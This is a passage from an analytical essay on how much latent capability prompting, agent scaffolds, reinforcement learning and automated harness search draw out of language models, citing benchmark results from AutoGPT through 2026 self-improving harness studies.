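Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, was more cautious. He asked what the program had accomplished so far and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he acknowledged that some users found it handy for market research. In the short term he expected it to remain "severely limited" and to work best on bounded tasks with clear steps. He predicted that "GPT-5 versions of these systems will be much more robust". But he also thought its tendency to get stuck in loops was easy to fix, and that it was reasonable to expect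 several large jumps in capability as people improved its parts.

Mowshowitz welcomed AutoGPT because he wanted to avoid what he called an "agent overhang". If people were going to turn models into agents anyway, he preferred that they start with weak ones, so that nobody would suddenly have to deal with a very capable agent. Christiano's "dry tinder" argument leads to much the same conclusion.

Another sceptic, Sarah Constantin, doubted that programs like AutoGPT were a step towards dangerous AI. As Mowshowitz summarises her argument, a dangerous AI would need a causal model of the world, and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes. She didn't expect anyone to build one in the 2020s. Her prediction was about AI that could threaten humanity, so AutoGPT's troubles with market research are little evidence for it.

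In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked". Chen also gave a good diagnosis of the problem, which was that agents could plan better than they could act reliably.

### Loops, lost goals and low scores

AutoGPT often repeated itself, strayed from its task or left work unfinished. One likely cause was its memory. GPT-4's context window was small, and once an early step had dropped out of it, the model had access to that step only if the program retrieved the right record. Otherwise it might repeat a failed search. BabyAGI had similar trouble. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reported that general-purpose agents could do little beyond making lists, and that BabyAGI needed a lot of human help to write and test code.

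A test of AutoGPT on everyday research questions came in November 2023 from Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*. They wrote 466 questions that are easy for people but take several steps, such as finding how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial. People answered 92% correctly. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper on a later agent, lists scores on the 300 questions whose answers are private:

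| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |

AutoGPT answered 15 of 300 questions correctly overall, three more than GPT-4 did without tools. Mialon and colleagues called its results disappointing and suspected that its prompts and settings were the cause. GPT-4 did much better when a person picked its plugins (add-on tools) for each question, so AutoGPT was using only part of GPT-4's ability. METR later found that AutoGPT did worse than a basic agent with the same model, which supports this conclusion.

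*WebArena* (2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. With the researchers' own simple agent, GPT-4 completed 11.7% of the tasks, while people completed 78.2% of a sample. The prompt told the model to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. Without that instruction it completed 14.4% of all tasks, though it also recognised fewer of the impossible ones (44% instead of 78%).

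*SWE-bench* (2023), which introduced the test of real software problems, reported that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The models received some files from the project and had to write a fix without running anything. The figure therefore doesn't measure what agents could do at the time, although people often cite it as evidence that they were hopeless.

AutoGPT's design did better on narrower tasks. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023) found that an AutoGPT-style agent using GPT-4 beat models that other researchers had trained specifically for the same decision tasks. Those tasks have a limited set of actions and a clear end, like the bounded uses that Mowshowitz expected to work first.

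### How errors compound

A long task can fail even when nearly every step goes well. As with chains of thought, the success rates of the steps multiply, and over 50 independent steps small differences matter a great deal:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

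Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% makes success on the 50-step task nearly eight times as likely, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. This is why GPT-4 could seem so capable in conversation, where a user checks each reply, and fail when it ran unsupervised.

The GAIA scores fall in roughly this way. Level 1 questions take up to five steps and Level 2 about five to ten. GPT-4 with plugins solved 30.3% of Level 1 questions. If a Level 2 question were like two Level 1 questions in a row, GPT-4 would solve 30.3% of 30.3%, or 9.2%, of Level 2 questions, and it actually solved 9.7%. The match is partly luck, since the harder questions also need more kinds of tools.

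Real agents can recover from mistakes, which the simple calculation leaves out. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and repairs four out of five of its errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. A scaffold can help, for example by running tests on code. But AutoGPT mostly relied on GPT-4 to judge its own work. When the model accepted a wrong result, the program saved it, and later steps built on it.

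### What better scaffolds got out of GPT-4

People kept building scaffolds for GPT-4 and its close successors, and some worked much better. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores of 15.0% for GPT-4 in a basic agent and 35.5% for GPT-4 in AWM, a 2024 scaffold that saves and reuses routines from earlier tasks. It also lists 45.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, in AgentOccam, which mainly simplifies the web pages and the choice of actions.

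*MMAC-Copilot* reports that an agent called FRIDAY raised GPT-4's score on GAIA's private questions to 24.3%. That is almost five times AutoGPT's score, but FRIDAY still answered only about 6% of the Level 3 questions correctly.

In 2024, Princeton researchers released SWE-agent, a scaffold for software tasks with commands for searching and editing code designed for a language model. With it, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench and 18% of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier problems. Agentless, which came out a few months later, replaced the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence in which the model finds the faulty code, writes several repairs, and uses tests to choose one. With GPT-4o it eventually solved 32% of the Lite problems. The models differ slightly, but the result counts somewhat against AutoGPT's approach of letting the model decide what to do next, because one of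 the best scaffolds for this generation of models took most of that decision away.

GPT-4 had latent capability that AutoGPT did not bring out. On WebArena, a better scaffold raised the same model's success rate by about 20 percentage points, though researchers took about a year to find it. Even with that scaffold, GPT-4 failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks, which people usually finish in under two minutes.

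### Newer models in a simple loop

Models from 2025 do far better with little scaffolding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that, with its general-purpose agent, Claude Opus 4 scores 64.8% on GAIA and GPT-4.1 scores 49.7%. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model that was not trained to reason at length, as later ones were. Recent models also do well on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with mini-SWE-agent, which has no task queue or vector database.

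Better models account for only part of the rise from AutoGPT's 5% to 64.8%. The 2025 agent had better tools than AutoGPT and was tested on GAIA's 165 public questions, whose answers an agent with a browser might find online. FRIDAY's 24.3% is a fairer figure for GPT-4, but it is still about 40 points below the 2025 agent's score.

A clean test would run the original GPT-4 in the 2025 agent, but outside researchers can no longer do this because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026. They could still do the reverse, because Mialon and colleagues recorded exactly which version of AutoGPT they used. Adapting that version to a current model would show how much of the old failure remains. If the new model succeeded, the 2023 scaffold would have been good enough.

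Around the end of 2024, Herd reviewed the 2023 post and judged that progress had been "a bit slower" than expected. Herd gave two main reasons. Written reasoning didn't work as well by default as Herd had assumed, and models needed special training to get good at it. Agents also struggled to read web pages from the pages' code, until newer models could view the pages as images. Herd added that companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

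Two of these explanations concern the model, and a prompt could not have supplied what was missing. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy also credits training. He attributes most of that year's progress to companies "chewing through the overhang" of a new training stage, in which models practise on tasks that software can check. He uses "overhang" in a different sense, to mean untapped gains from training methods, which developers could obtain only by changing the model's weights.

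### Wrong about GPT-4, or early?

Defenders of the 2023 enthusiasm can fairly say it was early, because agents now do long tasks in a loop much like AutoGPT's. Good results on the coding test did not require the more elaborate parts, such as BabyAGI's separate prompts for creating and ranking tasks. Mowshowitz was the most accurate of the forecasters, since he expected bounded uses first and much better agents with the next generation of models.

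But calling the expectation "early" concedes a point against the overhang view. If the loop needed a better model, then GPT-4 didn't have a latent ability to work alone for long periods. Herd and Palihapitiya both gave a deadline of about a year, and by spring 2024 the best agents still failed most tasks on all three benchmarks. Nobody can prove that a perfect scaffold for GPT-4 didn't exist, but many people had a strong commercial reason to look for one, and the improvements they found added tens of percentage points on some tests over a year or two.

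The episode fits Christiano's account better, since the loop became more valuable as models made fewer mistakes per step. That growth could still look sudden to a user because errors compound. Someone who gave up on agents when models got 95% of steps right, and tried again at 99%, would find that the same loop now usually completed a 50-step job that it had almost always failed.

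## How prompted reasoning became trained reasoning

Agents became more reliable after 2023 partly because developers trained reasoning models. These models can produce chains of thought thousands of tokens long, checking their work and starting over as they go. The change from prompting to training took less than three years and began when researchers used prompting to produce training data.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning

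Two months after Wei and colleagues published the prompting method, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write its reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions whose answers are known.
2. Throw away every attempt that reached a wrong answer.
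3. Fine-tune the original model on the attempts that are left.
4. Have the fine-tuned model try the questions again, and repeat until the score stops rising.

The method doesn't require people to write thousands of solutions or check the reasoning. With it, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark where Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" had lowered GPT-3's score. That was 35.9 points higher than GPT-J scored with worked examples in the prompt, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

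Training also made this small model much better at addition than prompting had. Prompted with worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds of the loop, it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on sums without any working.

The loop has a limit, because a question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the right answer as a hint, having it write reasoning that led to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. Researchers still debate this limit in much larger systems.

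### o1, September 2024

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used model trained to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (a hard maths exam for top school students) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| PhD-level physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
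| PhD-level chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| PhD-level biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

(The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME.) The gains are largest in maths and physics. Similarly, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that prompted reasoning helps mainly with maths and logic.

ARC Prize described o1 as the "let's think step by step" idea applied in training as well as in use. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) presents o1 as the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner had predicted three months earlier. That description is fair, but no user could have achieved this unhobbling with a prompt. When OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 of GPT-4o's answers, the model's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

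OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute spent on training, and also with the compute spent on each answer. People outside the company saw a sudden jump because they had no access to the intermediate versions.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pretraining, and repeated these steps:

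1. The model answers the same question 16 times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward. For maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Attempts also earn a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
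4. It changes the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative one less likely. Two safeguards stop the model from changing too much at once.

If we ignore the reward for layout and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

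DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when scored by majority vote. DeepSeek did not show it how to reason, but its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

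DeepSeek still used a prompt, putting every question into a template with instructions to reason first and then answer. The 15.6% therefore presumably already includes any gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and the other 62 points came on top of that.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. It also rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

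### Does this training add ability?

If R1-Zero's skill was already in the base model, reinforcement learning is a very effective form of elicitation, and the base model had an enormous overhang. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes this view. It compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, which teams make much faster over a season without changing the chassis or engine. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if the model were learning the maths from scratch.

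Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.01%. The average scores are then:

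| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

Training more than quadruples the score for a single attempt. But with 11 or more attempts, the base model scores higher because it still occasionally solves B.

Yue and colleagues found crossings like this in maths, programming and visual reasoning, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, they also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger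 model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

A later experiment gives fuller numbers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's algorithm:

| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
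| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The base model's score rose sharply, from 7.4% to 53.3%, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap in the last row amounts to two problems.

A high pass@256 is also less useful than it looks, because someone has to recognise the right answer among 256. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 programming olympiad, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when it chose which programs to submit, and OpenAI estimates that it would have scored 156 with a random choice. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so it could write the right programs but couldn't pick them out when limited to 50. People can get a base model's pass@256 performance in practice on tasks with an automatic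 checker, such as code with good tests, but on other tasks they would need an answer key.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Some of the published crossings may not be real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and that result didn't hold after correcting for testing nine models. The length limits also distort the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version on 12.2%.

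Yang then tested models on 1,060 problems that hadn't appeared in training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model, at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss in 128 attempts.

Training helped with hard problems on average, but it caused losses because the model got stuck repeating one wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

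Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real learning. In their runs, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Their version of the algorithm can learn from a group of failures by making those wrong answers less likely. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

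Another reply is that the training runs were too short. NVIDIA trained a small model for about 16,000 GPU-hours with ProRL, a method that limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy and regularly resets that copy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports single-attempt gains of 14.7 points on maths and 54.8 on logic puzzles. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that ProRL expanded what the model could solve, but that progress stalled after thousands of steps.

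The ProRL model is also one of the two small models that fell behind their base models in Yang's test, so longer training did not prevent the loss on new maths problems. The case for ProRL is stronger on logic puzzles, where the starting model had the most to learn, but Yang's 1,060 problems didn't include any.

Gains are clearer when the model gets outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of their ability, then applied reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so the result resembles what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

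The model's training before reinforcement learning may matter too. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to a model with 1 billion weights at various stages of its pretraining. Scores rose for both 1 and 32 attempts, except that the score for 32 attempts fell when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. Such fine-tuning can't explain every crossing, because Chen and colleagues trained directly from a base model and saw one by the sixteenth attempt.

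Papers from the autumn of 2026 still contradict the optimists. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its score with one attempt by 2.1 points but cut its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake the trained one given enough attempts, under two assumptions: roughly, that training makes the model worse at some problem, and that the hardest problem is one of those it gets worse at. If training does not make the model worse at the hardest problem, the proof does not guarantee that the base model will overtake it.

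### Why the answer depends on the length of the problem

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts. Whether training "adds" an ability therefore depends on how many attempts we allow the base model and how long the solution is.

Suppose training only raises a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99%, and errors are independent. On a 50-step problem, the base model succeeds about 0.5% of the time and the trained model 61%. The base model has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so we would conclude from a pass@k test that it already had the ability. On a 200-step problem, the trained model succeeds 13% of the time and the base model about once in 1.4 billion attempts. We would now conclude from the same test that training had created a new ability, though the model learned the same thing in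 both cases.

So both sides can be right about their own examples. Most of the experiments use short competition problems and models with 1 to 32 billion weights, a setup that favours the elicitation view. These experiments are weaker evidence about the long tasks that agents now do.

### Getting much of the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's better solutions more frequent, a different sampling method might do the same without changing the weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by favouring solutions whose full text has a high probability under the base model.

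Lowering the temperature doesn't quite do this, because it works on one token at a time. For example, a solution might open in two ways. Opening A has a 40% chance and leads to one continuation. Opening B has a 60% chance and leads to three equally likely continuations, so each of its complete solutions has a 20% chance. The most likely solution therefore starts with A, even though B is the more likely first step. If we raise the first-step probabilities to the fourth power and rescale them, the model picks A only 16% of the time. If we instead do this to the probabilities of whole solutions, it picks A 84% of the time.

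Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the second method. Their program writes part of a solution, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps the old or the new version by a rule that favours the likelier one. It does this ten times for each block of text. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem, were:

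| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The new sampling method achieves 87% of the maths gain from reinforcement learning and outperforms it on programming, using about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This is strong evidence of latent capability in a fixed model. But lowering the temperature alone produces two-thirds of the maths gain, which means that much of the apparent benefit of training came from a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues tested the same base model on the same problems with a lower temperature and a more forgiving grader, and it scored 64.5%.

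The training run was also modest. The trained model's answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. R1-Zero learned to write far longer solutions, and the experiment doesn't show that better sampling could have produced them.

### What the old prompt adds now

Asking a model to reason helps little once it reasons by default. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They gave eight models the 198 science questions from their politeness tests, asking each question 25 times.

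The prompt raised the average scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about 3 points and lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's by 3.3. Their answers took 20% to 80% longer. Among models without this training, the prompt added 13.5 points for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but a statistically insignificant 4.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Many of these models wrote out some reasoning even without being told whether to, so the gain over normal use was smaller than these figures.

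Written reasoning may still matter despite these results. To measure how much the reasoning itself contributes, researchers have to stop the model from writing it.

### How far models get without written reasoning

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason before answering. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it correctly answered half of the questions that take people that long. Time horizons measured this way have doubled every 373 days since 2019.

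METR originally estimated that the length of software tasks models can complete with written reasoning doubles every 182 days. At that rate, it grows roughly 16-fold over two years, compared with roughly 4-fold without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverge after GPT-4 and most gains in capability since then have come from written reasoning.

The direction is believable, but the ratio is uncertain. The 95% interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's figure of 182 days. METR measured long software tasks, while Ward and colleagues used mostly short questions, and an AI model estimated many of their human times. Requiring an immediate answer may also impair models trained to reason first. The two sources of progress aren't separate, because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning also writes better reasoning.

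### Would training have got there anyway?

Training would almost certainly have taught models to write out short solutions even without the prompt, since researchers were already training models to do so years before Wei and colleagues published it. The prompt let people get the benefit earlier, from models that nobody had trained for it. It also reduced the number of worked examples that training required, from thousands in earlier projects to ten in STaR. Most of the original gain is now part of how models normally answer, so a forecast that includes it as both a prompting gain and a training gain counts it twice.

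Prompting was a much poorer guide to how much written reasoning could improve results. In early 2024, someone who tried the usual prompts and majority voting on the best available models could have concluded that the models were bad at olympiad-style maths and likely to remain so for a while. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6% on AIME even when prompted to reason first, and 77.9% after 10,400 training steps.

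## Whether AI systems can improve their own prompts and scaffolds

People found most of the prompts and scaffolds described so far by hand, one idea at a time. A language model can also write them, and ordinary software can test each one. If each improvement made the next easier to find, elicitation would become a form of self-improvement that takes little compute, and it might reveal a fixed model's latent capability in days instead of years.

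### Propose, score, keep, repeat

Nearly all the systems that attempt this run the same loop:

1. Run the current prompt or harness on a set of tasks and record the scores.
2. Show a language model the results and have it propose a change.
3. Run the changed version on the tasks.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and return to step 2.

The systems differ mainly in what the model can change and how much information it gets first. OPRO, from 2023, changes only a prompt. The model gets a list of earlier prompts with their scores and writes a new one. With DSPy, a developer writes a program made of several model calls, and an optimiser such as GEPA improves the prompts inside it. GEPA has a model read records of past attempts and describe what went wrong.

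*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Self-Taught Optimizer as a system that has one program write other programs, then revises the first program according to how well the others perform.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over the whole harness. The paper estimates that OPRO works with about 2,000 tokens of information per step and GEPA with about 8,000. Meta-Harness saves the code, scores and full logs of every harness it has tried, and a single test can add 10 million tokens. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, searches these files much as a programmer would and then proposes a new harness. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

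In a text-classification test, the median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read the logs, compared with 34.6% when it saw only earlier code and scores and 34.9% when it also got summaries. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

### From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and programs it into itself. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

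After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in the test, up from 20.0%. By then it had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each task, and used a model to choose among them.

The rise is real but looks less dramatic beside scaffolds built by people. The public scaffolds that Guo and colleagues list for Claude 3.5 Sonnet score between 33.6% and 53.6% on this benchmark, so the search mostly caught up with existing designs, starting well below the worst of them and ending a little below the best. The 50.0% score is also somewhat inflated because the agent was selected partly on the same tasks.

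Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. It scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. When the researchers switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%. So the system had found generally useful features, though finding them took about two weeks and a lot of paid model use.

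### Results on tasks outside the search

Meta-Harness also found improvements that carry over to new tasks. On nine text-classification datasets not used in the search, its harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. Its method for picking useful solved examples from a large collection raised the average score of five models on 200 olympiad-level maths problems from 34.1% to 38.8%, but ordinary keyword search of the same collection reached 37.5%, only 1.3 points lower.

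Its best-known result, 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6, was measured on the same 89 tasks used to guide the search. The score is 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks, above that of Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from.

In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 studies what a GPT-5-mini agent did on about 20 tasks and then rewrites the agent's instructions, tools and memory. Across 13 sets of separate test tasks, the rewritten agents averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for a human-designed chain-of-thought scaffold and 59.0% for OPRO. The lead was large in algebra (92.7% against 81.5%) but only one task out of 55 on software problems from the SymPy project. ReCreate cost 36% to 82% less than ADAS, an earlier search system that needed about $500 to produce one agent from 20 tasks.

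A stronger model rewrote a weaker one's scaffold, so this is not quite self-improvement. When GPT-5-mini rewrote its own scaffold, the rewritten scaffolds failed to beat human-designed ones in most areas.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automated harness revision with using the same computation for extra attempts. Across three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the original harness averaged 68.2%. After five rounds of automated revision without access to the tests, the average was 67.4%. When the models instead made five attempts with the original harness and chose their best one, the average was 72.3%. Even when the revision process had access to test results, it raised the average by only about 2 points.

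The search method was AHE with one component switched off. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% for AHE with GPT-5.4 on the previous version of the benchmark. AHE's developers used tests from that benchmark during the search, which may explain much of the difference.

Other held-out results are more favourable. In *Raven* (2026), a system called HarnessBank improved the performance of a frozen Qwen3.6-27B on new tasks from all seven benchmarks tried. Six of the gains met the researchers' statistical criterion, and the seventh was measured on only 26 test tasks. But the comparison was with a single attempt in the original harness, so extra attempts might have done as well.

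### Five scaffolds and 184 solved issues

Hao and colleagues also argue that human-built scaffolds leave a lot of room for automated search. They compared how five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, did on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147. Together the five solved 184, so the best one missed 37 issues that the same model solved in another scaffold.

Rerunning a single scaffold would produce a similar gap. In Liu and Han's tests, repeating an unchanged run changed 13% of outcomes on hard problems. Suppose the best agent always solves 108 of the 300 issues, never solves 114, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 78. On average, it would solve 147 issues per run, and two runs would disagree on 39, or 13%. Over five runs, it would solve 108 + 78 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 184 issues at least once.

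The match with 184 is partly a coincidence, since Liu and Han used newer models and different problems. But it shows that the total of 184 is evidence of headroom only if someone also measures what five reruns would give.

The overlap between the agents is slightly better evidence that the scaffolds suit different problems. The five agents had only 52 solved issues in common, while five runs of the imaginary agent would have about 110. Part of the difference is because the other four agents were weaker, solving 102 to 119 issues each. The scaffolds probably suit different problems, but that doesn't mean a single scaffold could solve all 184 issues.

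### Building a harness for unfamiliar games

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) is the most careful test of the loop so far. It used games from ARC-AGI-3. Starting from almost nothing and with no human edits, each model used OpenCode to write a harness, a program that calls the same model to play the games. The model then received the scores and logs from five development games and could revise the program twice. Another 20 games were held out.

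The researchers ran nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times each, which gave 27 separate lines of development. Each line had three versions, and each version played all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

| | Score before revision | Gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.1 | +8.4 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.5 | +2.8 |

The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may have done nothing on average or helped moderately. The study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. The evidence for the 5.6-point gap between the two rows is stronger, since its interval, from 1.8 to 9.8, excludes zero. Much of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the games the models had studied.

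The average hides large changes in both directions. One line with GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 29.2 to 53.6 on the held-out games after a revision to its memory and move limits. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after revisions that replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and brief notes. The second harness also became much cheaper to run, despite its lower score. The researchers repeated the evaluations for one large gain and one large loss, and the repeats again showed a gain and a loss.

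The models were poor at leaving a good program alone. They could have kept the existing version at either revision, but they changed it all 54 times, by a median of 449 lines. If they had instead kept whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.5 points (interval 0.8 to 8.7). This rule is step 4 of the loop, which the models had skipped. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of it only after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

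The final harnesses still had much room for improvement. With Claude Opus 5, they averaged 40.0 on the held-out games, while Tycho, a harness developed with human guidance, scored 100 on every public game with the same model. People used the full public set to choose Tycho's design, so the comparison isn't even, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

The researchers estimated that another round for all 27 lines would cost about $5,200, or less than $200 per line, so money was not much of an obstacle.

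### When the gains add up to a limit

Suppose the first round of a loop produces a gain *g*, and each later round produces a fixed fraction *r* of the gain before it. The total is

S = g + rg + r²g + r³g + …

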